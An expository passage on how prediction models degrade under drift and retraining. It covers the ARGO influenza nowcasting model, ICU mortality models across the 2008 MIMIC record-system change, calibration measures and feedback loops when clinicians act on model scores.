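Yang and colleagues built a model that uses those data. They called it ARGO, for autoregression with Google search data. An autoregression predicts a series from its own past values, and ARGO adds search terms to it:

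y_t = μ + Σ α_j y_(t−j) + Σ β_i X_(i,t) + error

Here y_t is the log odds of the CDC's figure for week t, and the first sum runs over the figures for the previous 52 weeks. X_(i,t) is the logarithm of the search volume for term i in week t, and the second sum runs over 100 terms. α_j and β_i are the weights on each past week and each term.

The team fitted the model again every week on the latest 104 weeks, a compromise between a short and a long window. That leaves 153 numbers to estimate from 104 records, and ordinary regression has no unique answer when there are more unknowns than records. So ARGO chooses the weights that minimise

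(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all α_j and β_i)

The second part is called an L1 penalty. If a model has one input, scaled so that its squares sum to 1, and ordinary regression would give it a weight of b, the penalty moves that weight towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. With λ = 0.4, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.6 and a weight of 0.1 becomes exactly 0. A penalty on the squares of the weights (an L2 penalty) would instead divide each weight by the same number. If it reduced 0.8 to 0.6, it would reduce 0.1 to 0.075, so the weak input would stay in the model.

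This matters because of the chance correlations described above. With 104 independent records and 100 irrelevant terms, the largest accidental correlation would be about 0.26. An L1 penalty of the right size removes most such terms entirely, but it also understates the effects of the useful ones. The team set λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the window, testing it on the rest and keeping the value that predicted best. On data from 2007 to early 2009, the L1 version's error was 36% lower than that from repeating the previous week's CDC figure, while the L2 version's error was 17% higher.

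The next table compares four methods by root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. Each error is divided by the error from repeating last week's figure, so a value below 1 means that the method was more accurate than doing that. One comparison model, an earlier one by Santillana and others, also reweights search terms on a two-year window but leaves out past flu levels. Another uses only the last three weeks of flu levels.

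| Period | ARGO | Search terms only, refitted | Past flu levels only, refitted | Google Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 2010–11 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| 2011–12 | 0.81 | 2.03 | 1.05 | 3.02 |
| 2012–13 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 4.45 |
| 2013–14 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2014–15 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| March 2009 to July 2015 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

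These results come from a test on historical data. The CDC revises its figures for weeks after first publishing them, so a live system would have trained on less accurate numbers. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the figures available each week, ARGO's relative error over the whole period was 0.57, compared with 2.00 for Google Flu Trends.

### Search terms that enter and leave the model

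The published weights show that in an average week ARGO gave a nonzero weight to only 14 of the 100 search terms, while the earlier model without past flu levels used 38. Once a model includes last week's level of influenza, most search terms add little. The previous week's figure had a strong influence throughout, and figures from half a year and a year earlier sometimes helped. Terms such as "march vacation" were on the list for the first year, but ARGO often gave them a weight of zero.

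The weights also changed when conditions changed. In the week ending 2 May 2009, at the start of the pandemic, ARGO's estimate was too low because the past levels pulled it towards a normal spring. The next week's fit shifted weight from the past levels to the searches, and the estimates recovered. In the winter of 2012–13, a surge of searches caused errors in every model that used them. ARGO shifted weight among the search terms and the past weeks, and its estimate of the peak was one week off, while that of Google Flu Trends was about four weeks off.

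The list of candidate terms stayed the same after May 2010, so selection could not add useful new phrases. The input data were also unstable, because Google Trends, the public source of search volumes, returns slightly different histories on different days. When Yang and colleagues downloaded data for the same terms on 25 days in April 2015, they got 25 different sets of estimates for the same past weeks. Including past flu levels reduced this problem too. Across the 25 sets, the standard deviation of ARGO's mean absolute error was 0.017, compared with 0.049 for the earlier model, and Yang and colleagues describe ARGO as three times as stable.

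### Why frequent retraining worked here

In the hospital example, retraining on recent data made the model worse, so it is worth asking why weekly retraining did so well with influenza. The table suggests that refitting the search terms was only part of it. The model that did this without past flu levels was far better than Google Flu Trends, but in 2011–12 its error was still twice that of repeating last week's figure. Past levels on their own were barely better than repetition. The combination beat both in every season. (The table cannot isolate the effect of retraining frequency, because Google Flu Trends also used different terms and different search data.)

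Past levels help because they keep the estimate close to the last official figure. Suppose the true level stays at 4%, but a change in the search engine raises the search-based estimate to 6%. A model that relies only on searches will be wrong by 2 points every week until someone refits it. A model that puts a weight of 0.8 on last week's official figure and 0.2 on the search-based estimate will estimate 4.4%, even before retraining has corrected the weights. The error cannot build up, because a new official figure comes in each week.

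Both the anchor and the retraining depend on how quickly outcomes arrive. The CDC's figures come out within a week or two, so errors show up soon after a search term stops tracking flu. The lung transplant team in the first section would have had to wait a year for its outcomes.

Other researchers got similar results by repairing Google Flu Trends instead of replacing it. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model that estimates current flu levels from past ones and is constantly refitted. Adding Google's estimates to this model cut its average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the training window. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) corrected Google's newest estimate with a regression that used the previous weeks' official figures and Google's estimates. This lowered the mean squared error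 by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13.

Kandula and Shaman also think that critics have been too hard on the service. Earlier studies compared it with the CDC's final figures, which are not available when the estimates are made. The CDC's first published figures also contain errors. Outside 2012–13, the mean squared error of Google Flu Trends was 2.5 times that of those first figures, which is poor but not unreasonable for an estimate that arrived about a week sooner. After correction, its error was smaller than that of the first figures. Google had closed the service in 2015, four years before they showed this, without giving a reason.

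ARGO had several successors. *Using electronic health records and Internet search information for accurate influenza forecasting* reports that a version of ARGO that used health records had errors about 20% to 35% below those of earlier internet-based systems. Yang, Ning and Kou (2021), in *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics*, extended the method to individual states, where search data are much noisier. Of the models they tested, only theirs, ARGOX, beat repeating last week's figure in all 51 places. Ning, Hussain and Wang (2024), in *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking*, grouped related search terms so that they tend to enter or leave the model together. This reduced the national error for the period from 2009 to March 2020 from 0.261 to 0.246 percentage points, a small gain relative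 to the 0.352 error from repeating last week's figure.

### What COVID-19 did to the official figures

Weekly retraining seemed at first to handle the pandemic. ARGOX's 2019–20 results run to 21 March 2020. Its mean squared error that season was 0.835, up from 0.301 the year before, but the error from repeating the previous week's figure rose just as steeply, to 1.150, so ARGOX's error was still a little over a quarter lower, as usual.

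Influenza searches tracked illness less closely after COVID-19 emerged. Cai and Sousa-Pinto (2022), in *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, compared the year after the first confirmed US case with the year before. The correlation between influenza searches and the CDC's figures for flu-like illness fell from 0.902 to 0.643. The correlation between the same searches and the amount of news about influenza hardly changed (0.707 before and 0.746 after), which suggests that people were searching because of what they read. In 6 of the first 13 weeks, searches were above the range predicted from the previous four years.

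This kind of drift had happened before, and a weekly refit can adjust for it. The distortion of the official figures was harder to correct. COVID-19 also causes fever, cough and a sore throat, so the CDC's count of flu-like illness included many COVID-19 patients. If 2% of visits are for influenza and 4% are for COVID-19, the CDC's figure could be 6%. A model that predicts 6% is then perfectly accurate by the usual test but three times too high as an estimate of influenza. Retraining will not correct this, because the model is trained on the inflated figure, and the anchor will not correct it either, because it pulls the estimate towards 6%.

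Researchers have handled the pandemic in different ways. Ma, Ning and Yang (2023), in *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States*, kept the same target and added COVID-19 case counts to the inputs. For each state, they ran the older influenza model alongside one that also used neighbouring states' COVID-19 cases, and used whichever had the smaller error over the last 15 weeks. Ning and colleagues left the pandemic out of their main results because they doubted that the figures still measured influenza. When they included the years up to 2023, their model beat its rivals in 47 of 51 places, compared with 42 before the pandemic. The model still predicted the official figure better than its rivals in most places, but that result cannot show how well it tracked influenza.

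Some forecasters now drop the seasons affected by a pandemic. *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?* (2024) describes models refitted every week on data that stop in May 2019. *Flusion* (2024) describes a model for influenza hospital admissions whose training data excluded the two COVID-19 seasons from 2020 to 2022 and the two seasons touched by the 2009 pandemic. The model was meant to learn how a normal season rises and falls, and pandemic data would have misrepresented that pattern. Yang and colleagues had a different aim when they found the 2009 data the most useful of all for dealing with the basketball searches. They needed to know which searches follow influenza at any time of year, and an epidemic outside the usual season was ideal for that.

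Hospital admissions for influenza are a cleaner target than flu-like illness, and Ning and colleagues suggest laboratory-confirmed admissions as an alternative for their own method. But the national reporting system that *Flusion* relies on began collecting these admissions in 2020 and recorded hardly any influenza in its first two years. By autumn 2023 it contained only one normal season, so *Flusion* also had to use older training data, including flu-like illness figures from before the pandemic.

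## Intensive care predictions across a change of record system

A hospital that replaces its record software can have little data from the new system, just as influenza forecasters had little data on hospital admissions when the national reporting system was new. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched its intensive care records from a system called CareVue to one called MetaVision, and the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. Heart rate was as useful to doctors as before, but a model that read it from code 211 now had an empty column.

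Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much accuracy several kinds of model lost when the record system changed and how much of it yearly retraining restored. The models date from 2019, but all of them lost accuracy, so the problem is not limited to one method.

### How the study worked

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public research database of the hospital's intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012. To protect privacy, its curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. Researchers could not tell which patients came first, so they usually split the patients into training and test sets at random. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true year of each admission under a special agreement.

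The data covered 21,877 patients over 15, each with a first intensive care stay of at least 36 hours. The inputs were seven demographic facts and hourly averages of 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours. More than 90% of the hourly values were missing, because staff measure most things only occasionally. For each measurement and hour, the models therefore received the latest value, whether staff had taken the measurement in that hour, and the time since they last had. The main task was to predict death in intensive care, which happened to 7.4% of the patients. The other was to predict a stay of more than three days.

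The team prepared the measurements in four ways. The raw version had a separate column for each of the 181 codes. The second used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many columns in a few, to reduce these to 68 columns. For the third, software matched the text description of each code to concepts in a medical dictionary. For the last, clinical aggregation, the team used expert knowledge to sort the 181 codes by hand into 68 clinical concepts, then converted the values to common units and averaged them. The heart rate group contains codes 211 and 220045, and the white blood cell count group contains three codes from the old system and one from the new.

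They then trained four types of model on each version: logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and two neural networks for time series, LSTM and GRU-D. GRU-D is designed for data with many gaps. They tested each model on every year from 2003 onwards after training it on 2001–2002 only, on the prior year only, or on the full history up to the test year.

### What the switch did to accuracy

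The table gives the results for predicting death when the team retrained every year on the full history. The largest fall is the difference between the result in the first test year and the worst result in a later year.

| Model | Mean AUROC, raw codes | Mean AUROC, grouped codes | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
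| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The random forest's AUROC fell by 0.29 even though it was retrained every year on all available data. With grouped codes, it fell by 0.06. For long stays, grouping reduced its largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03.

The automatic methods did not do as well. Compressing the columns gave lower accuracy than using the raw codes. Matching codes by their descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM still did not recover.

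### Why yearly retraining was slow to help

Suppose two patients have heart rates of 80 and 130. Before the switch, those values are in column 211, and a model can learn that the second patient is at higher risk. After the switch, column 211 is blank for both patients and the values are in column 220045, which was blank for everyone in the training data. A model cannot learn the effect of a column that was always blank, so it treats the two patients alike. If heart rate were its only input, its AUROC would drop to 0.5.

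The first retraining after the switch can use the new columns, but it has few records to train on. The study averaged about 1,800 stays and 135 deaths a year. Logistic regression and the random forest used a separate set of columns for each hour, so 181 codes became 13,032 columns. The models had to identify which of several thousand new columns mattered from about 135 deaths, whereas in the lung transplant study 60 deaths were too few to estimate 15 coefficients.

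The old records also outnumber the new ones. If each year supplied the same number of patients and the switch came at the start of 2008, a model fitted a year later would have seven years of old records and one of new. Its settings, such as maximum tree depth, would be tuned to data that were seven-eighths old. A year after that, new records would still make up only two-ninths of the data. Nestor and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results. Only GRU-D began to recover after about two years, and they suggest that its handling of missing values may have helped.

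A shorter training window drops the old codes sooner. In *Rethinking clinical prediction*, an earlier workshop paper that used only random forests, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018) found that models trained only on the prior year lost accuracy abruptly during the switch. Within about a year, however, that window contains only records from the new system. Models trained once on raw codes from 2001–2002 had no way to recover. Only models that used grouped codes and the full history stayed accurate throughout. Much of the bias that the theory of window choice attributes to old data came here from the column labels, and grouping the codes removed it without discarding any patients.

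### Why random splits hid the problem

A random split puts records from both systems into both the training and test sets, so, as in the worked example, the model is not tested on a system it hasn't seen. On random splits, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 with raw codes and 0.86 with grouped codes, so grouping looked like a small improvement. When Nestor and colleagues tested year by year, the averages were 0.76 with raw codes and 0.85 with grouped codes. With raw codes, the AUROC was even lower in the worst year, when doctors would have been using a broken model.

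In October 2015 the same hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which replaced the codes for every diagnosis. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using the same kinds of input as two commercial products. They trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and did not retrain them. The AUROC of a neural network with a wide range of inputs, including diagnosis codes, fell from 0.729 to 0.525 by 2017–2019, little better than chance. Without the diagnosis codes, it fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. On random splits, the usual test, the network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them, so that test did not reveal the risk of including them.

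The diagnosis codes do not fully explain the drop in performance. Removing them made almost no difference for logistic regression, and its AUROC still fell from 0.715 to 0.633. One possible reason is that the recorded outcome changed. The study dates the onset of sepsis partly by when staff take samples to look for bacteria, and over the years staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours. The average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission, although patients may not have been falling ill any later.

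### What exactly failed

The models failed after the 2008 switch because they depended on the recording system, not because the relation between a patient's body and the risk of death had reversed. Grouping the codes so that the same measurements shared a name removed most of the loss in performance, and nearly all of it for logistic regression. If a fast heart rate had begun to indicate a lower risk of death, grouping would have preserved the old relation and the models would still have been wrong.

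Heart rate is connected with survival, so the remedy is to map the new code to the old one rather than ignore the input, as the best model did with the hospital door in the worked example. The door had no real connection with illness. The link between risk and a particular column was spurious because it held only while the hospital used CareVue. Before 2008, a blank under 211 meant that nobody had measured the patient's heart rate in that hour, but afterwards it meant only that the hospital had new software. The probability of death given the recorded inputs could therefore change a great deal while the probability given the patient's actual condition stayed the same.

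Grouping did not remove the whole loss, perhaps partly because models also learn from when and how often staff take measurements. Pike (2026) studied this separately in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, matching the variables between databases and then training models on 7,762 Boston patients from the MetaVision years. Pike tested them on 21,682 later Boston patients and 43,878 patients from a database of 204 hospitals. Adding the course of each measurement over 48 hours to its latest value raised AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870 in Boston and from 0.790 to 0.819 in the 204 hospitals. Adding the timing and frequency of measurements as well raised AUROC to 0.876 in Boston but left it almost unchanged in the 204 hospitals, at 0.818.

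When Pike trained on the many hospitals instead, the timing and frequency of measurements did improve the predictions, and the improvement carried over to Boston. A model trained on varied measurement habits may learn the patterns that hold across hospitals. When Pike deleted some of the measurements from the test records, the timing inputs no longer improved the predictions. Retraining on records with the same share of measurements deleted restored the improvement.

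Grouping codes by hand takes a lot of work, and the 68 groups apply only to this database. *Deep Learning to Jointly Schema Match, Impute, and Transform Databases* (2022) reports that many MIMIC codes from one record system have no known counterpart in the other. It also describes another hospital that changed systems in 2018 and had thousands of possible matches, too many for anyone to review.

### How much retraining helps when drift is gradual

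Retraining helped the Perth emergency department model, where change was less abrupt. The earlier comparison used AUROC and daily bed error. Williams and colleagues also report two common measures of predicted probabilities.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for an admission and 0 for a discharge. Suppose a model gives three children admission probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and only the third is admitted. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.087. A lower score is better, and a model can lower it by separating admitted from discharged children more sharply or by giving probabilities closer to the true frequencies.

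Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the second of these. To calculate it, one sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability and takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Suppose 80 children have an average prediction of 0.10 and 12 of them (15%) need a bed, while 20 have an average prediction of 0.60 and 14 of them (70%) need one. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. A low ECE does not make a model useful, because predicting the overall admission rate for every child would give an ECE of zero without helping to identify which children need a bed.

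With weekly retraining, the Perth model's Brier score was 0.113, compared with 0.123 for the version that was never retrained. Predicting the overall admission rate of 20.2% for every child would score 0.161, so the unretrained version's improvement on that baseline was about a fifth smaller than the retrained model's. The typical gap between predicted and observed frequencies was about three percentage points with weekly retraining (ECE 0.031) and five without it (ECE 0.052).

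The static model also mostly underestimated the risk of admission. Its calibration intercept, which should be 0, was 0.321, compared with 0.034 for the weekly model. If the error were the same for every child on the log-odds scale, the true odds of admission would be 38% higher than predicted, and a child with a predicted probability of 20% would have a true probability of about 26%. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, would have shown little of the benefit of frequent updates. It was 84.6% with weekly retraining and 84.0% to 84.4% with retraining at intervals of six months to three years.

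### Stable AUROC and more alerts

Some models lose almost no ranking ability even without retraining. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two German hospitals, a community hospital (M) and one specialising in heart disease and diabetes (H). They trained on data up to 2017 at M and from 2017 to 2018 at H, then tested on later years. The table compares the first test year with the last, which was always 2021.

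| Hospital and condition | AUROC | Share of patients with the condition | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, kidney injury | 0.905 to 0.907 | 14.6% to 17.6% | 22.4% to 26.6% |
| M, delirium | 0.976 to 0.962 | 2.2% to 2.6% | 10.8% to 15.4% |
| M, sepsis | 0.963 to 0.956 | 1.7% to 1.7% | 11.9% to 17.2% |
| H, kidney injury | 0.908 to 0.914 | 25.2% to 25.6% | 32.7% to 32.8% |
| H, delirium | 0.947 to 0.936 | 3.3% to 2.9% | 20.6% to 20.5% |
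| H, sepsis | 0.974 to 0.984 | 3.7% to 3.9% | 12.8% to 12.8% |

No difference in AUROC between years was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of stability for the rarer conditions, because they have few cases each year and the test could easily miss a one-point fall.

The calibration curves, which plot predicted against observed risk, shifted for sepsis and delirium at hospital M and slightly for sepsis at hospital H, but not for kidney injury at either. ECE did not clearly trend upward, probably because it weights each bin by its number of patients, and the curves at M shifted mainly at high predicted risks, which few patients have.

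Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that the difference between conditions comes from how the hospitals record them. They identified kidney injury by a fixed rule based on laboratory values, but they identified sepsis and delirium by the diagnosis codes that staff assigned at discharge, and coding habits change. The team ruled out sample size and rarity as explanations, because neither shrinking the kidney injury data nor making the condition rarer produced a shift. They did not test the coding explanation.

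The most visible change was at hospital M, where the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%. The share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%, so nearly all the extra alerts were false. The false positive rate rose for all three conditions. The team thinks this was probably because patients' records contained more observations each year, although records at hospital H also grew and its alerts did not increase. The rise began before the pandemic, so COVID-19 cannot fully explain it.

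The study nevertheless concludes that the models remained just as useful, based on a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (true alerts − false alerts × t/(1−t)) / number of patients

Here t is the predicted risk at which the system raises an alert. For sepsis at hospital M, t was 2.67%, so t/(1−t) is 0.027 and one true alert offsets about 36 false ones. At that rate, five more false alerts per 100 patients lower the measure as much as missing one extra case of sepsis in about 730 patients. The measure can therefore stay nearly flat while a ward's workload rises by almost half. Whether the models were still as useful depends on whether nurses keep responding when they receive that many false alerts.

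### When older data help

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues left out hospital H's records from before 2017, partly because staff had recorded delirium much less often in earlier years. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied more generally whether to leave out older data. They simulated 50 periods of 5,000 cases each and tested a logistic regression on the last period, extending its training window progressively further back. When nothing changed over time, AUROC rose slightly as the window grew, then levelled off. Under covariate shift alone, a longer window did no harm either. Under concept drift, AUROC held steady at first and then declined.

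They then used records of 1,307,789 students at 23 US community colleges to predict who would return for a second year. They tested all models on the students who entered in 2021, using training data from as far back as 2010. Adding older data modestly improved the predictions at some colleges and made no difference at others. At the remaining colleges, AUROC rose and then fell as the team added older years.

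The college data give weaker evidence about the cause than the simulation does. Across all the colleges and windows, neither covariate shift nor concept drift had a significant relation with AUROC. Concept drift was significantly associated with lower AUROC only in the largest third of the training sets, and the team made that split after the overall analysis had found no significant relation. Concept drift is also hard to estimate from real records because the true relation between inputs and outcomes is unknown.

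Training on older data can also help one group and harm another. When only one of two simulated groups drifted, a longer training window made predictions worse for that group and better for the stable one. At the colleges, larger differences in concept drift between groups were associated with larger gaps in AUROC. In Boston, Nestor and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more slowly for patients with private insurance than for those on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

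Yao and colleagues warn against adding old data without checking for drift, but they give no rule for how far back to go. The answer can depend on how the data are prepared. In the Boston results, using the full history worked best with grouped codes but slowed the recovery with raw codes.

### Which measure reveals the drift

AUROC and calibration respond to different changes, as a study at the University of Michigan shows. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, ran a model for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that patients often catch in hospital, on live data for a year without showing its output to staff. They compared the results with those from the previous year, which came from the hospital's research database. Later they extracted the live year's patients from the research database as well, which let them split the change into two parts:

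total change = (change between years, research data) + (change from research to live data, same year)

The AUROC was 0.778 in the earlier year. In the live year, it was 0.783 on research data and 0.767 on live data. The ranking therefore did not get worse over time, and the small loss came from the way the live system collected data. For example, replacing the live medication histories with the research versions raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the year. The Brier score, in contrast, worsened mostly between the years, from 0.163 to 0.186, and was only slightly higher on live data, at 0.189.

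The change in AUROC could easily be due to chance. Only about 0.6% of patients caught the infection, so a model that gave everyone that probability would have a Brier score of about 0.006. A score of 0.163 means the model's outputs were far too high to read as probabilities in either year. The study is better evidence that the two measures can reflect different causes than that the model was ever well calibrated.

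*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) shows a similar contrast in credit models tested on data from their own period and from another one. AUROC was 0.007 to 0.017 higher in the other period, but the Brier score was worse by almost 0.05. ECE was 0.071 to 0.081, and recalibration removed 64% to 93% of it. Part of the change in the Brier score may reflect a different default rate, since the score depends on how common the outcome is. The Perth comparison avoids that problem because both versions of the model were scored on the same children.

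AUROC falls when a model loses inputs that distinguish one patient from another, as happened in Boston, whereas a general rise in risk mainly affects calibration. Drift was largest where a hospital changed its codes and the model used them directly, and small where the inputs and the recorded outcome kept their meaning, as with vital signs in the sepsis study and kidney injury in Germany. Monitoring only AUROC would have revealed the Boston failure at once but might have let the Perth model underpredict admissions for years. At hospital M, even ECE gave little warning, and the clearest sign was the number of alerts.

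## Hospital models that change the outcomes they are later trained on

The Perth and Michigan teams ran their models without letting staff act on the output, so the models could not affect the outcomes in the records. Once doctors act on a model's score, they treat the patients it flags, the treatment changes those patients' outcomes, and the changed outcomes go into the records later used to retrain the model. This feedback loop takes two forms, error amplification and contamination bias.

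In error amplification, a false alarm changes a patient's care in a way that makes the alarm come true. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intensive care model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. Doctors who believe the prediction switch from treatment to palliative care, which relieves pain but does not try to cure, and the patient dies. The record now shows a correct prediction, so a model retrained on it will flag more patients like this one. The same loop does not start when the model misses a patient who would die despite treatment, because the patient is still treated and the death is recorded accurately.

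In contamination bias, a correct alarm leads to treatment that works. The patient recovers, so the record contains serious warning signs followed by a good outcome. After enough of these cases, the signs look harmless in the training data.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients because of one warning sign, and 60 of them would have a cardiac arrest without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the arrests. The new records show 30 arrests among these 100 patients, so a model retrained only on those records learns a risk of 30%, although the risk without extra treatment is still 60%. If 10% of patients without the sign have an arrest, the sign used to multiply the risk by six and now seems to multiply it by three. If treatment had prevented 50 arrests, patients with and without the sign would have had the same arrest rate, and the retrained model would have given the sign no weight.

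The sign, unlike the east door in the worked example, has a real connection with the outcome. That connection fades from the records while staff act on the sign and returns if they stop, for instance because a retrained model no longer raises the alarm.

Both forms can affect the same group. If false alarms also caused arrests in 10 of the 40 patients who were never in danger, the records would show 40 arrests. That total is closer to the true 60, but 40 of the 100 records would contain an outcome the model changed.

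Ordinary medical care can hide a warning sign in the same way, without any machine learning. Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, tested how well single measurements predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin did no better than chance and much worse than age, even though low haemoglobin can indicate severe bleeding. Ellis and colleagues attribute this to successful treatment, since doctors can treat bleeding but not age. The comparison was deliberately simple and cannot rule out other explanations, but it shows why a model trained on hospital records may give more weight to risks that doctors cannot treat.

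### Training on data shaped by the previous model

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, describe the loop with a formula called repeated risk minimisation. They take it from work by Perdomo and others on performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of L(y, f_θ(x)) over records (x, y) drawn from D(θ_t)

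Here θ_t stands for the settings of the current model, f_θ(x) is the prediction for a patient with inputs x, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. D(θ_t) is the distribution of records that arises while the hospital uses the current model. This distribution depends on the model, whereas in the earlier examples of drift it changed for reasons outside the model.

Repeated retraining settles when a model retrained on the records produced by its own use does not change. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out when this happens for a score that prompts preventive treatment. A high score leads to more treatment, so fewer events occur and the retrained model gives a lower score. A low score has the opposite effect. For each kind of patient, exactly one score stays the same after retraining. Successive models approach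 that score if staff respond only mildly to changes in the score and the risk responds only mildly to treatment. If the combined response is too strong, the scores end up alternating between two values indefinitely.

The count above can illustrate both cases. Suppose first that staff adjust their efforts in proportion to the score, preventing half of the 60 arrests when the score is 60% and a quarter when it is 30%. The first model gives a score of 60%, and 30 arrests occur. The next model, trained on that result, gives 30%, so staff do less and 45 arrests occur. The scores that follow are 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and they eventually settle at 40%. At that score, staff prevent a third of the 60 arrests and the other 40 occur, as predicted.

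The settled model is perfectly calibrated against the hospital's records, but a doctor deciding whether to give extra treatment needs to know the risk without it, which is still 60%. Patients are also worse off than if the hospital had never retrained, with 40 arrests per 100 flagged patients instead of 30. This comparison does not account for the cost of treatment, which was higher under the first model because more treatment was given. Liley and colleagues therefore define the goal as minimizing bad outcomes for a fixed budget, and give an example in which the settled score does not achieve it.

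Suppose staff give extra treatment to every patient who scores above 40% and to nobody else. The first model gives patients with the sign a score of 60%, so staff treat them, and the next model learns 30%. Under that model they get no extra treatment, so 60 arrests occur and the third model learns 60% again. Patients with the same sign therefore get extra treatment only under alternate versions of the model.

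Error amplification can also reach a stable state. If every patient flagged in error goes on to have the predicted outcome, a model that flags everyone is perfectly accurate on the recorded data, which leaves no errors for retraining to correct.

Liley and colleagues use the term "naive updating" for fitting a new score to recent data and replacing the old score with it. The first score estimates the risk when no score is in use, while the second estimates the risk when doctors are acting on the first. Once the hospital removes the first score, the second describes conditions that no longer exist. For example, doctors might learn from a score that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission and take patients off it. A new score that links those patients' original prescriptions to their later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger.

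Better statistics will not solve this problem. Liley and colleagues show that a model can perform worse in use after an update even when the update uses a better fitting method, which could lead the model's owner to reject that method. Naive updating is safe if nobody acts on the score, for instance if doctors use it only to tell patients what to expect.

The results on settling assume unlimited data, a new set of patients each time, training on the latest round only, and no other changes at the hospital. The last assumption matters most in practice. A sign may stop predicting arrests because the disease has changed, in which case retraining is the right response, or because the hospital has become good at preventing arrests, in which case retraining is harmful. The records may look the same in both cases.

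Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the old score and adding the new one, so that staff treat patients according to the first score and then again according to the risk that remains. Each score then keeps its original meaning. However, staff would have to act on every score in turn, the cost has no upper limit, and the scores change chaotically in some of their examples. This part of the work was not peer reviewed.

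### Simulating false alarms that come true

Adam and colleagues simulated error amplification with MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the Boston hospital whose change of record system disrupted many models. They avoided that problem by first matching the old and new codes. Their 2020 data covered 31,269 patients, about 10% of whom died. They trained a model on the earliest two years, then applied it to each later year, altered the records and retrained it.

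If the model flags a patient who survived, the simulation changes the recorded outcome to death with probability p. All other records stay as they are.

With unaltered records, a random forest that the team retrained every year did much better than one they never retrained, but it did worse when the model's use had altered the records. A model's owner therefore needs to know whether using the model changes its future training data before deciding to retrain it.

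AUROC may not reveal the damage even when the test records are accurate. In one test, Adam and colleagues started with a logistic regression that had a false positive rate of 0.2. The rate rose with each update, while the AUROC, measured on unaltered outcomes, stayed level. The model still ranked patients in about the same order, but its cutoff moved down the ranking.

This happened even though the team reset the cutoff after every update to keep the rate at 0.2. Suppose 1,000 patients would survive, and the model flags 200 of them, who are then recorded as deaths. A new cutoff that flags 20% of the 800 recorded survivors would flag another 160 patients. If the ranking stays the same, the new model will flag 360 of the next 1,000 true survivors, and the model after that will flag 488 of 1,000. In the simulation, the rate rose more slowly when the team also used older, unaltered records.

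Testing a model on altered records makes it look even better. If every wrongly flagged patient dies, the records contain no false alarms. All the recorded survivors then have scores below the cutoff, which raises the AUROC. A model can therefore seem stable or even improved while it gets worse. A silent trial, in which nobody sees the model's output, cannot reveal the problem because the predictions cannot affect outcomes. Adam and colleagues suggest checking whether the share of recorded deaths that the model had flagged rises after deployment, since each wrongly flagged patient who dies is recorded as a correct prediction.

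The 2022 paper examines which choices make the loop worse, including the cutoff for raising an alarm. Teams often choose the cutoff with the best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of deaths that the model predicts. On the Boston data, that cutoff had a false positive rate of 0.19. Adam and colleagues compared it with a stricter cutoff that had a rate of 0.09 and a slightly lower initial F1 score. From about 2002 to the end of the data in 2019, the stricter cutoff gave the better AUROC on average.

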